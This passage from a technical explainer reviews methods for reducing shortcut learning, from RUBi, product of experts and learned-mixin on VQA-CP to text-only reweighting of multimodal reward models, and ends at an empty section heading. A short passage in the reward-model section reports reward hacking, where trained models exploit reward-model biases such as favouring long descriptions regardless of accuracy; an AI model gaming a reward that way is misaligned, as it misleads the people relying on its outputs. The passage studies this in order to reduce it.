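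Each answer's mask value also multiplies the gradient that reaches that answer's score, so the effect on learning is not quite the same as multiplying the loss by a weight. A low value for "green" weakens the signal to raise the score for "green", even though the loss is higher, while the signal to lower the score for "yellow" stays strong.

The benefit of the second loss depended on the main model. On VQA-CP, a benchmark whose common answers differ between training and testing, it raised the accuracy of Cadene and colleagues' own model by only one percentage point. With UpDn, a widely used VQA model of the time, RUBi scored 44.2% with the second loss and 39.5% without it. UpDn alone scored 39.7%, so in this case the mask helped only when the second loss trained the question-only branch to learn the biases in the questions.

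### Product of experts

A product of experts combines the two models' probabilities during training:

p̂(a) ∝ p(a) × b(a)

Here p(a) is the main model's probability for answer a, and b(a) is the bias-only model's. The results are rescaled to add up to 1. The loss depends on the combined probability p̂, but testing uses only the main model.

If the main model gives "yellow" and "green" 0.5 each, the normalized product equals the bias-only model's 0.9 and 0.1, which is already the best prediction possible from the question alone. Learning that bananas are usually yellow therefore doesn't reduce the loss. The main model can reduce it only by using the image.

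The product weights examples implicitly. On a yes/no question where the shortcut misleads, the bias-only model might give the correct answer a probability of only 0.1. The table shows the size of the gradient on the main model's logit (the number it converts into a probability), which is 1 − p for the ordinary loss, 0.9 × (1 − p) for direct weighting and 1 − p̂ for the product.

| Main model's probability for the correct answer | Ordinary loss | Direct weighting | Product of experts |
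|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.08 |

When the main model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, the product of experts gives it only 0.5, because the bias-only model is equally confident in the wrong answer. Training with the product therefore keeps pushing the main model towards the correct answer, whereas direct weighting has almost stopped doing so. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) also notes that the gradient is the same as in ordinary training if the bias-only model is unsure, and that the main model learns very little from the example if the bias-only model is confident and correct.

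The product's gradient is 1.8 times the ordinary gradient in the first row and 5 times in the second. As the main model becomes more confident, the ratio approaches (1 − b)/b, which is 9 here. This limit is a fixed weight, so the product can lose its effect when a large network fits all its training data, just as group weights do.

On text tasks, the product did better than direct weighting in some tests and worse in others. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a fact-checking test in which the claim alone gives no clue to the label. Ordinary training scored 56.5%, RUBi 57.6%, direct weighting with γ = 2 64.0%, and the product 66.3%. On one test of sentence inference, direct weighting improved on ordinary training by 2.5 points and the product by 1.6.

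### Which shortcuts the bias-only model finds

The bias-only model can take the full input. Sanh and colleagues gave the full input to a small language model with only 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million in the main model. In sentence inference, the small model learned known shortcuts on its own, such as predicting that one sentence follows from another when they share many words.

Training the main model in a product with it raised accuracy from 26.7% to 56.4% on test examples where this overlap was misleading. Accuracy fell from 98.1% to 81.1% where the overlap pointed to the right answer, and from 84.5% to 81.4% on ordinary data. Adding back the ordinary loss recovered much of the lost accuracy but gave up about half of the gain.

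Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also extend the product to several bias-only models, one for each suspected shortcut, which could matter if a model has more than one shortcut available. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that image classifiers relied more on backgrounds than on watermarks. They suggest, based on classifiers trained on different combinations of the two, that removing a weak shortcut could increase reliance on a stronger one. If the same happens in VQA, weights from a question-only model could shift a model's reliance from a text shortcut to an image shortcut.

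### Learned-mixin

Multiplying the two models' predictions is justified if the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent given the correct answer. This can fail when the main model can recognise the examples on which the bias-only model is unreliable. The main model may then learn to cancel the bias-only model's prediction, and it still applies this correction after the bias-only model is removed.

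Clark and colleagues demonstrated this with another artificial token, which was usually informative but random in a minority of examples, which were marked. On those examples, an unbiased model would give the token's label a probability of about 33%. The model trained with the product gave it 22.5%, so it had become biased against the token.

Their alternative, learned-mixin, lets the main model choose how much to trust the bias-only model on each example:

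p̂(a) ∝ p(a) × b(a)^g(x)

The main model computes g(x), a number that is zero or more, from its last hidden layer. If g is 1, this is the ordinary product, and if g is 0, the bias-only model has no influence. In the experiment with the marked examples, learned-mixin gave the suggested label 34.5%, close to the unbiased value, and overall accuracy rose from 71.9% to 75.8%.

The method learned to give the bias-only model a large weight, g, mostly where that model's usual answer was right. In VQA training, g was 5.61 for a "how many animals" question with the common answer "2", but 0.17 for a "how many birds" question with the answer "17".

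The main model can also set g close to zero everywhere and learn the shortcut itself. A version called learned-mixin+H discourages this by penalising a spread-out bias term, which pushes g up. But a high g can overcorrect. For a fixed g, the best main model without access to the image has

p(a) ∝ b(a)^(1 − g)

With g = 1, the model gives yellow and green equal probabilities. With g = 2, it gives yellow 0.1 and green 0.9, the reverse of their frequencies in training. The penalty can therefore reward a model for this reversal. In practice g varies between questions, so this calculation does not show how often learned-mixin+H reverses its answers.

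### Results on VQA-CP

To create VQA-CP, *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* grouped questions by their first few words and their correct answer, and divided these groups between the training and test sets. The procedure also ensured that most concepts in the test set appeared in training. For questions beginning "what sport", the most common answer is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in testing. For questions about the colour of bananas, 80% of training answers are "yellow", while most test answers are "green".

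The table shows accuracy on the second version of the benchmark, VQA-CP v2. The two papers used different main models, so each method should be compared with ordinary training in the same paper.

| Paper | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cadene and colleagues | Ordinary training | 38.46% |
| | Balanced sampling of answers | 40.38% |
| | Balanced sampling within each question type | 42.11% |
| | RUBi | 47.11% |
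| Clark and colleagues | Ordinary training | 39.18% |
| | Direct weighting | 40.06% |
| | Product of experts | 39.93% |
| | Learned-mixin | 48.69% |
| | Learned-mixin+H | 52.05% |

Balancing within question types worked better than balancing the whole dataset, as expected if the shortcut is a link between the question and the answer. Direct weighting and the product barely helped, so a stronger gradient on the exceptions was not enough by itself. The large gain came when the main model could learn how much weight to give the bias-only model's predictions.

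The gains also came mostly from questions with few plausible answers. The next table shows accuracy by answer type, using UpDn as the main model for learned-mixin.

| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUBi's main model, ordinary training | 42.85% | 12.81% | 43.20% |
| RUBi | 68.65% | 20.28% | 43.18% |
| UpDn, ordinary training | 42.27% | 11.93% | 46.05% |
| Learned-mixin | 72.78% | 14.61% | 45.58% |
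| Learned-mixin+H | 72.58% | 31.12% | 46.97% |

Accuracy hardly changed on questions about colours, objects and activities, which are in the "other" category. It should have risen there too if these methods had made the models much better at using images. By contrast, a model can improve on yes/no questions just by switching to the answer that was less common in training.

### Exploiting the reversed answers

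Teney and colleagues (2020) tested an extreme form of such switching in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*. They wrote a program that used only the first few words of a question and picked an answer at random, with answers that were rarer in training more likely to be picked. It scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions, higher than every published method in their comparison. On "other" questions, which have many possible answers, it scored 0.02%.

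They criticised three common practices. The first is designing methods around the way VQA-CP was made. For instance, Clark and colleagues' bias-only model takes as input the same 65 question types used to divide the data. Designers can also exploit the reversal unintentionally, by keeping the settings that score best.

The second problem is that VQA-CP has no official validation set, so most researchers chose their settings on the test set. Clark and colleagues chose the penalty strength in learned-mixin+H this way and acknowledged it as an important caveat. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (2022) repeats these criticisms and says that researchers tuned nearly all VQA-CP methods on the test set.

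The third problem is that researchers usually checked performance on ordinary data by training a new copy of the model on VQA v2 and testing it there. The paired images in VQA v2 make its answers more balanced, so a method that reverses answer frequencies has less to reverse. The new copy can therefore do well on ordinary data even if the model trained on VQA-CP would not.

To demonstrate this, Teney and colleagues held out 8,000 questions from the VQA-CP training set and tested a simple method of their own. It pairs questions with random images and penalises the model for giving the correct answer anyway. The table compares two strengths of this penalty.

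| Training | Held-out questions from VQA-CP training | VQA-CP test | VQA v2, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.7% | 38.8% | 59.9% |
| Penalty of strength 5 | 59.3% | 51.2% | 59.2% |
| Penalty of strength 12 | 54.2% | 55.4% | 57.2% |

The stronger penalty gave the best test score but lowered accuracy on the held-out questions by 10.5 points. Measured by retraining on VQA v2, the loss would have been only 2.7 points. On "other" questions in the test set, the weaker penalty raised accuracy by 2.0 points and the stronger one by only 0.3. The weaker penalty may therefore have made the model somewhat better at using images, but most of its 12-point overall gain came from something else.

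Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both held-out and out-of-distribution data, and focusing on questions in the "other" category. A high overall score on VQA-CP is weak evidence that a model uses the image, though their results do not prove that RUBi or learned-mixin works only by reversing answers.

VQA-CP has nevertheless stayed in use. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) describes the two versions of VQA-CP as the main benchmarks for bias in VQA. The survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) notes that VQA-CP tests only one kind of change, in the link between questions and answers.

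### Losses on ordinary data and the replies

Even with retraining, many methods lost accuracy on VQA v2. RUBi lowered it from 63.1% to 61.2%. Learned-mixin scored 63.3%, almost the same as UpDn's 63.5%, but learned-mixin+H scored only 56.4%. *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering via Distinguishing Superficially Similar Instances* (2022) attributes such losses to overcorrection. Any method that reduces reliance on the shortcut can also be expected to lose some accuracy, because the shortcut gives correct answers on data with the usual answer frequencies.

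One response was to keep the useful part of the question's influence. Niu and colleagues train a main model together with separate question-only and image-only branches, and keep the question-only branch for testing. They score each answer once using all the branches and once with only the question available, then subtract the second score from the first. They show that RUBi and learned-mixin are special cases of this framework.

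With UpDn, one version of their method raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.7% to 49.7% and kept accuracy on VQA v2 at 63.7%. This avoids the usual drop in accuracy on VQA v2 but does not fully answer Teney and colleagues' criticism, because the VQA v2 result comes from a retrained model and accuracy on VQA-CP's "other" questions fell from 46.1% to 45.2%.

Niu and Zhang (2021), in *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering*, accept that many methods assume very different or even reversed answers in testing. They say that such methods are useful only where the test distribution is known in advance. Their solution trains a new model, the student, on a mixture of the correct answer and the prediction of a debiased teacher. The weight of the correct answer is

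w = L_ordinary / (L_ordinary + L_debiased)

where the two terms are the losses of an ordinary and a debiased prediction on that example. If the losses are 0.2 and 0.8, the shortcut probably helped the ordinary prediction, so the correct answer gets a weight of 0.2 and the debiased prediction 0.8. If the debiased prediction has the lower loss, the student learns mostly from the correct answer.

In one example, a picture shows one man in a blue shirt and another in a white shirt, so both colours are correct. "White" is a common training answer, and the debiased teacher wrongly lowers its score, but the weights let the student learn it anyway. The weight of the correct answer was below 0.05 for 9.6% of training examples in VQA-CP but only 0.4% in VQA v2, so the method intervenes less when the data are more balanced.

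Niu and Zhang report that the student stayed competitive on VQA-CP with little or no loss of accuracy on VQA v2. But the method depends on a good debiased teacher, and the teacher is never trained on the out-of-distribution data it is supposed to represent.

### Rescaling the loss by answer frequency

A simpler method replaces the bias-only model with counts. Guo, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *Loss re-scaling VQA*, treat the question shortcut as class imbalance within each question type. They found that in trained models, the loss was large when the model gave a rare answer and the correct one was common, but small when it gave a common answer and the correct one was rare. Training therefore did little to correct the second kind of mistake.

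Their weight for an answer is

μ = (N − n) / n

where N is the number of training answers for that question type and n is the number of times this answer occurs. If "2" is the answer to 80% of "how many" questions and "4" to 4%, their weights are 0.25 and 24. With b as the answer's share, this is (1 − b)/b, the same weight that the product of experts approaches when the main model is confident.

These weights give rare answers more total weight than common ones, rather than equal weight. In 100 questions, the 80 with the answer "2" would have a total weight of 20, and the four with the answer "4" would have a total of 96. Guo and colleagues smooth the weights and cap very large ones to keep training stable. After smoothing, the totals are about 66 and 96, so the rare answer still counts for more.

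Combining the weights with a component that discourages answers of the wrong type, such as "yes" to a "how many" question, raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 38.8% to 47.1%, close to RUBi's score. But UpDn's accuracy on VQA v2 fell from 62.1% to 55.5%, mostly because its accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 80.6% to 64.2%.

The experiment with LXMERT, which had been pretrained on images and text, used only the weights. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 66.4% on VQA-CP v2 and fell from 73.1% to 69.8% on VQA v2. Rescaling lowered accuracy on VQA v2 less with this better pretrained model, but the gain was again almost entirely on yes/no and number questions. Accuracy on "other" questions went from 61.2% to 61.4%.

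### Medical questions with reversed answers

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Cause-Effect Driven Optimization for Robust Medical Visual Question Answering with Language Biases*, apply loss rescaling to questions about medical images. Their method, CEDO, also uses different learning rates for the image and question parts of the model and adjusts conflicting gradients. They tested it on the medical datasets SLAKE and VQA-RAD, and on versions with changed answer frequencies, SLAKE-CP and VQA-RAD-CP.

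On SLAKE-CP, rescaling alone raised accuracy from 76.4% to 78.9%, and the full method reached 79.3%. It is unclear how much of this came from the weights. The published formula is

w = log(1 + exp(1 / (M × m)))

where M is the number of examples of a question type and m is the number with a given answer. For a type with 100 examples, an answer that occurs 80 times gets a weight of 0.693 and one that occurs four times gets 0.694. Weights this similar can hardly correct an imbalance, so either the code uses a different formula or the improvement has another cause.

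The new test sets also have a more extreme form of the weakness that Teney and colleagues found in VQA-CP. For each question type, Zhu and colleagues split examples with the most common answer between training and testing in a ratio of 39 to 1, and those with the second most common answer in a ratio of 1 to 39. Suppose a type has 600 questions with the answer "yes" and 400 with the answer "no". The training set gets 585 "yes" and 10 "no" answers, and the test set gets 15 "yes" and 390 "no" answers. A model that always answers "no", the rarer answer in training, is right on 96.3% of the test questions without using the images.

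The next table shows accuracy on closed questions, which have a limited set of answers such as "yes" and "no".

| Method | VQA-RAD-CP | Ordinary VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 15.3% | 76.5% |
| RUBi | 86.1% | 60.7% |
| CEDO | 96.5% | 73.2% |

CEDO did much better on the supposedly harder test than on the ordinary one, and its score on the harder test is close to what reversed guessing would achieve. RUBi shows the same pattern. Better use of the images would not explain why both methods do worse than UpDn on ordinary questions.

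The open questions in the ordinary datasets provide better evidence for CEDO, because their answers are harder to guess and the frequencies of those answers are not deliberately reversed. On these questions, CEDO improved on the accuracy of the model it builds on from 49.2% to 58.7% in VQA-RAD, but only from 80.5% to 81.1% in SLAKE. These results are for the full method, so they do not show what the weights contributed.

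## Reweighting with a text-only branch in multimodal reward models

A reward model scores another model's responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers use these scores in place of human judgement to train other models, so a shortcut in the reward model can spread to every model trained with it. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that multimodal reward models often judge responses from the text and neglect the image. They reduced this bias by using a text-only model to reweight the training examples, much as earlier researchers had used question-only models in VQA.

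### Learning from pairs of responses

A multimodal reward model takes an image v, a question q and a response a, and outputs one number, r(v, q, a). Its training data are pairs of responses to the same image and question, with a label for the better one. The better response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the difference between the two scores into a probability:

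P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), where m = r(v, q, chosen) − r(v, q, rejected)

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. If the margin m is 0, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. A margin of 2 gives a loss of 0.13, and a margin of −2, where the model prefers the wrong response, gives a loss of 2.13.

Both responses come with the same image, so anything the image alone adds to their scores cancels out of the margin. The image can change the margin only through how well it fits each response, while differences in length, wording and tone can change it directly. An image-only model would therefore always have a margin of zero, but a text-only model can learn a lot from such pairs.

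Developers mainly use a reward model's scores to train another model to produce higher-scoring responses (reinforcement learning) or to select the highest-scoring of N responses from a model (best-of-N selection). Both methods favour responses that the reward model overrates. If it gives long descriptions higher scores, the trained model learns to write long descriptions, whether or not they are accurate.

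This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task better. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it is especially serious in multimodal tasks because rewards that are based on text or only weakly tied to the image can hardly verify visual evidence. In its experiments, larger models and rewards that took the answer into account reduced the hacking but did not eliminate it.

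### Text cues in preference data

Some text cues are good evidence of a response's quality. For example, a response that ignores the question is bad whatever the image shows. Other cues only correlate with the preferred response. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* gives verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy as examples. *One Bias After Another* measured biases in five high-quality reward models for text and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist despite earlier work on them.

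Reward models can also learn which language model wrote a response. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small text-only reward model on 25 subsets of the data and compared how well it judged each pair of responses with and without that pair in the training data. In one dataset, with responses from 21 language models, the strongest predictor of the reward model's success was which models had written the responses. It did much worse on unseen pairs in which people had preferred the response from a model it usually scored low. When such pairs were in the training data, it tended to memorise them as exceptions, as the large image classifiers described earlier did with birds on unusual backgrounds.

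Persuasive text can mislead a multimodal model even when the model has the image. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 general-purpose models as judges of answers to questions about images. Adding a plausible explanation lowered the share of wrong answers the models rejected from 42.4% to 29.7%. The models also rejected fewer correct answers, so the explanations mainly made them more lenient.

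### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Li and colleagues used three datasets, which all contain images, questions and responses but differ in how their makers produced the preferences.

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Training questions | Pairs where the chosen response is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, rated four responses to each question | 79,258 | 59.8% |
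| POVID | The makers inserted false details into good responses | 16,336 | 31.5% |
| RLHF-V | People corrected errors in a model's responses | 5,265 | 67.8% |

They turned InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, into a reward model by replacing its final layer, which predicts text, with one that outputs a score. They kept the image encoder fixed and trained the rest separately on each of the three datasets. Each resulting reward model was tested on held-out pairs of responses from all three. The next table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model scored the chosen response higher. Random guessing would score 50%.

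| Training data | VLFeedback test | POVID test | RLHF-V test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Average accuracy was 91.4% in the three in-distribution tests and 68.1% in the six out-of-distribution tests. The model trained on POVID made no mistakes on its own test set but did slightly worse than chance on RLHF-V.

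The size of the datasets does not explain the gap. A model trained on only 3,000 VLFeedback questions averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, and training on all 79,258 questions raised this only to 79.3%. Question counts are not quite comparable across datasets, because each VLFeedback question has four responses, which can form up to six pairs, but this does not affect the comparison within VLFeedback.

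### Removing the images

Li and colleagues removed the images during training, testing or both to measure how much can be learned from the text alone. All the results below are from in-distribution tests.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| No | Yes | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% |
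| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

A model that never saw an image lost only 1.2 points on average. The last row gives more direct evidence about the ordinary reward models, which trained with images but lost only 2.8 points when the images were missing. They had therefore learned text patterns that were nearly sufficient on their own. The text-only models did poorly on the other datasets, so many of these patterns were specific to one dataset.

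Response length explains only part of the text-only models' accuracy. Always picking the shorter response would be right for at most 68.5% of POVID's training pairs, far below the text-only model's 99.5%. Li and colleagues also selected test pairs so that the chosen response was longer as often as the rejected one. On these pairs, the text-only models' accuracy fell slightly but stayed high.

POVID contains a less obvious cue. When its makers inserted false details into good responses, they often added descriptions irrelevant to the question. A model can therefore learn to reject responses with irrelevant descriptions without checking whether the descriptions are true. In one example, Li and colleagues slightly reworded both responses, and the models with and without images both preferred the wrong one. A single constructed example does not show how often this happens, but it is consistent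 with the POVID model's poor results elsewhere.

They also examined whether models rely on text cues because visual details are harder to learn. InternVL2 divides an image into smaller pieces before encoding it, and more pieces preserve finer detail. Allowing more pieces left in-distribution accuracy unchanged but modestly improved out-of-distribution accuracy for the models trained on POVID and RLHF-V. Going from 6 to 12 pieces hardly reduced the models' reliance on text. These results are consistent with the idea that networks first learn whatever is easiest, though sharper images could also improve accuracy simply because they contain more information.

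### Measuring the failure of the shortcut

A text-only reward model can also show where an ordinary one is likely to fail. Li and colleagues train both on the same data, starting from the same weights, and use the text-only model to divide an out-of-distribution test set into the pairs it gets right and those it gets wrong. They then compute the Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD) of the ordinary model:

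SFD = accuracy where the text-only model is right − accuracy where it is wrong

Suppose the text-only model is right on 600 of 1,000 pairs. If the ordinary model is right on 90% of these and on 50% of the other 400, its overall accuracy is 74% and its SFD is 40 points. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the SFD would be about zero.

The SFD of the ordinary reward models ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points over the six tests and averaged 39.5. The models' success thus depended heavily on whether the text-only model also succeeded. Li and colleagues compare SFD to worst-group accuracy, where the worst group is the examples that the text-only model gets wrong.

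SFD probably overstates reliance on shortcuts, because two models can make the same mistakes for other reasons. Some pairs have wrong labels or two almost equally good responses, and both models tend to get those wrong. Legitimate text cues, such as a response that contradicts itself, also help both models on the same pairs. SFD is more useful for comparing two training methods on the same test set than as an absolute measure of bias.

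### The two-branch algorithm

The method weights each training pair by its Shortcut-Failure Coefficient (SFC), which is the text-only model's share of the combined loss:

SFC = L_text / (L_full + L_text)

L_text is the loss of the text-only model on that pair, and L_full is the loss of the model that also sees the image. Training works as follows:

1. Make two identical copies of the reward model. One becomes the main branch, which receives the images, and the other the text-only branch.
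2. Have both branches score the two responses in each pair, and compute their Bradley–Terry losses.
3. Compute the SFC of each pair and treat it as a fixed number. If gradients passed through it, the main branch could reduce its loss partly by changing the weights.
4. Update the text-only branch with its ordinary loss, and the main branch with its loss multiplied by the SFC.
5. After training, discard the text-only branch.

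RUBi, the earlier two-branch method for VQA, used a question-only branch to change the main model's answer scores. Here the text-only branch affects only the weights given to training examples. Training requires a second model of the same size, but using the finished reward model takes no extra compute.

The next table gives some example pairs. The gradient columns show the size of the gradient with respect to the margin, which is 1 minus the probability the main branch gives to the correct choice.

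| L_text | L_full | Main branch's probability for the correct choice | Weight (SFC) | Gradient before weighting | Gradient after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.03 |

If a pair has a loss of 1.5 in the text-only branch and 0.3 in the main branch, the text alone is misleading but adding the image corrects the error, so the pair keeps most of its weight. If both losses are 0.1, the pair is easy with or without the image and gets half its usual weight.

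In the pair with losses of 0.05 and 0.6, the text-only branch is confident and right, while the main branch only slightly favors the right response. Without the weight, this pair would affect training more than the two above it, but the weight removes more than 90% of its effect. In the last row, the main branch prefers the wrong response, yet the mistake has almost no effect on training. The weighted loss of a pair never exceeds L_text, however wrong the main branch is.

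### What the weights favour

The weight is above 0.5 only if the main branch does better than the text-only branch on that pair. If the text misleads both branches equally, with a loss of 1.5 each, the weight is 0.5, the same as for a pair that is easy for both. The weights therefore single out only those exceptions to the shortcut where the main branch has begun to benefit from the image.

The two branches start as identical copies, so most weights should be close to 0.5 at first. If the main branch learned exactly the same text patterns as the text-only branch, the weights would stay at 0.5 and training would continue almost as usual. The method therefore needs the main branch to make some use of the image early in training. Weights based only on a question-only model's errors do not have this limitation, because they give exceptions to the text patterns more weight whether or not the main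 model has started to learn them.

The same feature gives some protection against wrong labels. A mislabelled pair is likely to have a high loss in both branches. If both losses are 2, the SFC is 0.5, whereas weighting directly by 1 minus the text-only model's probability for the label would give 0.86. People often disagree about which response is better, so this protection could matter in preference data. However, a correct exception that the main branch has not yet learned can have the same two losses as a mislabelled pair, and would then get the same reduced weight.

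Li and colleagues also train for only one pass through the data, so each pair's weight comes from models that have not yet trained on that pair. This avoids a problem with earlier methods, where the first model could memorise the exceptions. A single pass also makes the main branch less likely to fit every pair so closely that the weights lose their effect.

### Gains on other datasets

Average out-of-distribution accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, and average in-distribution accuracy fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. SFD fell in all six out-of-distribution tests. The out-of-distribution gain grew with the size of the InternVL2 model, from 6.4 points at 2 billion parameters to 6.8 at 4 billion and 10.4 at 8 billion.

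This is stronger evidence than most results on VQA-CP, where a method can succeed just by reversing the common answers. Li and colleagues' test sets were annotated using different methods, so a single reversal is unlikely to work on all of them. For example, the chosen response is usually the shorter one in POVID and the longer one in RLHF-V.

The experiments compare the method only with ordinary training, so they do not show whether the ratio of the two losses works better than a simpler weight, such as one based on the text-only loss alone.

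Li and colleagues also tested the reward models in best-of-64 selection. InternVL2-8B generated 64 responses to each question, a reward model picked one, and GPT-4o judged it. They used three benchmarks: MM-Vet, which covers a range of visual skills; LLaVA-Bench, which measures helpfulness; and MMHal-V, which checks for invented details. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Reward model's training data | Training method | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
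|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model | No selection | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback | Ordinary | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| | Reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID | Ordinary | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| | Reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V | Ordinary | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| | Reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Reweighting improved all nine scores. In three cases, selection with an ordinary reward model scored worse than no selection, but selection with the reweighted model scored better than both. Some of the other gains are small, such as 0.6 points on MM-Vet for POVID. The choice of training data mattered at least as much as the weights. On MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench, the ordinary model trained on VLFeedback beat the reweighted models trained on the other two datasets.

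The judge, GPT-4o, may have its own text biases. Cai and colleagues did not test it, but their results for other models suggest that it could rate a plausible response highly even if the image contradicts that response.

### The information-theory argument

Li and colleagues justify the SFC with information theory. Let T be the text, V the image and Y the label. The entropy H(Y|T) measures how uncertain the label remains, on average, once the text is known, and H(Y|T,V) measures what is left once the image is known too. For a well-trained model, the average loss approximates this entropy. Now let ρ be the fraction of the remaining uncertainty that the image removes:

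ρ = (H(Y|T) − H(Y|T,V)) / H(Y|T)

Then H(Y|T,V) = (1 − ρ) H(Y|T). Putting this into the formula for the SFC gives

SFC ≈ H(Y|T) / (H(Y|T) + (1 − ρ) H(Y|T)) = 1 / (2 − ρ)

As intended, the weight rises as the image removes more of the uncertainty. It is 0.5 when the image adds nothing (ρ = 0), about 0.71 when the image removes 60% of the uncertainty, and 1 when it removes all of it.

The derivation holds for averages, but the algorithm computes a weight for each pair. Extra information can't increase uncertainty on average, so the average ρ lies between 0 and 1 and the formula never gives a weight below 0.5. For a single pair, ρ can be negative and the weight can be lower. For example, losses of 0.05 and 0.6 give a ρ of −11, which makes no sense as a fraction of uncertainty, and a weight of 0.08. The derivation therefore doesn't justify the method's strongest down-weighting.

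A weight that low can still be useful. If the main branch has started to rely on the image and has become less confident in answers that can be inferred from the text alone, a strong gradient on such a pair could teach it the shortcut again. But the main branch may also have low confidence because it misread the image. For example, the image may show a yellow banana, with "yellow" as the chosen response and "green" as the rejected one. The text-only branch prefers the correct response because bananas are usually yellow, while the main branch misidentifies the colour as green because of the lighting. Training on this pair could help the main branch recognise colours, but the pair's weight is close to zero. The SFC can't distinguish the two cases because both branches' losses are the same in each.

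The derivation also assumes that both models have finished learning, but the algorithm applies the weights from the start of training. Early on, a high L_full may only mean that the main branch has not yet learned to use a difficult image.

Li and colleagues offer a second argument, based on group DRO. They treat each pair as its own group and suggest that the worst cases are those that cannot be solved from the text alone. The comparison works for L_text, since a higher text-only loss raises the weight, but it fails for L_full, because group DRO raises a group's weight when the main model's loss on it goes up, whereas the SFC lowers the weight. The experiments are better support for the method than either argument.

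### When text-only preference data helps

Later work found that reward models for images can learn a lot from preference data without images. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on each of more than ten datasets, including several made for text-only reward models. The next table shows six of these datasets. VL-RewardBench is a benchmark of response pairs, and the last column shows accuracy on the part that tests whether a response invents visual details.

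| Training data | Type | Average on multimodal benchmarks | Invented visual details |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Reward | Multimodal | 74.0% | 78.4% |
| RLAIF-V | Multimodal | 65.1% | 92.4% |
| MMPR | Multimodal | 64.0% | 95.5% |
| Ultra-Hard | Text only | 71.5% | 62.6% |
| Olmo-2 | Text only | 69.8% | 57.6% |
| Tulu-3 | Text only | 67.8% | 60.4% |

All three text-only datasets scored higher on average than two of the multimodal ones. Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the large amount of safety and mathematics material in the text data. But the text-only datasets did far worse at detecting invented details, which requires comparing the response with the image. An average over a whole benchmark can hide this weakness.

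They also tried to correct for length directly by dividing each score by the logarithm of the response's length, but found no improvement. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' length-balanced test, in which text-only models remained accurate when length was no longer informative.

*MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) starts training its reward model on text. The model writes out its reasoning and then names the better response. The first stage fine-tunes it on 40,000 text examples with explanations and applies reinforcement learning to 400,000 text-only preference pairs. The second stage uses 20,000 examples with captions in place of the images or videos, and teaches the model to reproduce its caption-based reasoning when given the images. The last stage applies reinforcement learning to 20,000 examples with the original images or videos.

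With InternVL3.5-8B, accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 66.6% after training only on the multimodal data and 75.9% after the full training. It fell to 68.8% without the text stage and to 72.6% without the final stage with images. The text stage therefore contributed more than the final stage, although removing it also removed the initial fine-tuning.

On invented details, the 8-billion-parameter model gained only 3.7 points, from 74.5% to 78.2%, but the 4-billion-parameter model gained 15.1, from 65.4% to 80.5%. So training on text first and then with images can also improve visual judgement.

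These results are compatible with Li and colleagues', because "text-only" means different things in the two cases. When a pair never had an image, the text contains all the evidence, and the model can learn patterns that are useful on new data, such as signs of bad arithmetic or unsafe advice. A text-only model trained on POVID pairs with their images removed mostly learns traces of how the makers produced the rejected responses. These traces are also easy to predict from text, but they aren't useful on new data.

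The SFC treats them alike because it depends only on the two losses. Its effect is fairly mild, however, since pairs that are equally easy for both branches keep a weight of 0.5, and a lesson that both learn at the same rate still contributes to training. The greater risk is with general lessons that the text-only branch learns faster, because the weight drops while the main branch is still learning them. Li and colleagues did not test their method on a large mixture of text-only and multimodal data like those in *BaseReward* and *MSRL*.

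### Testing the model's own sensitivity

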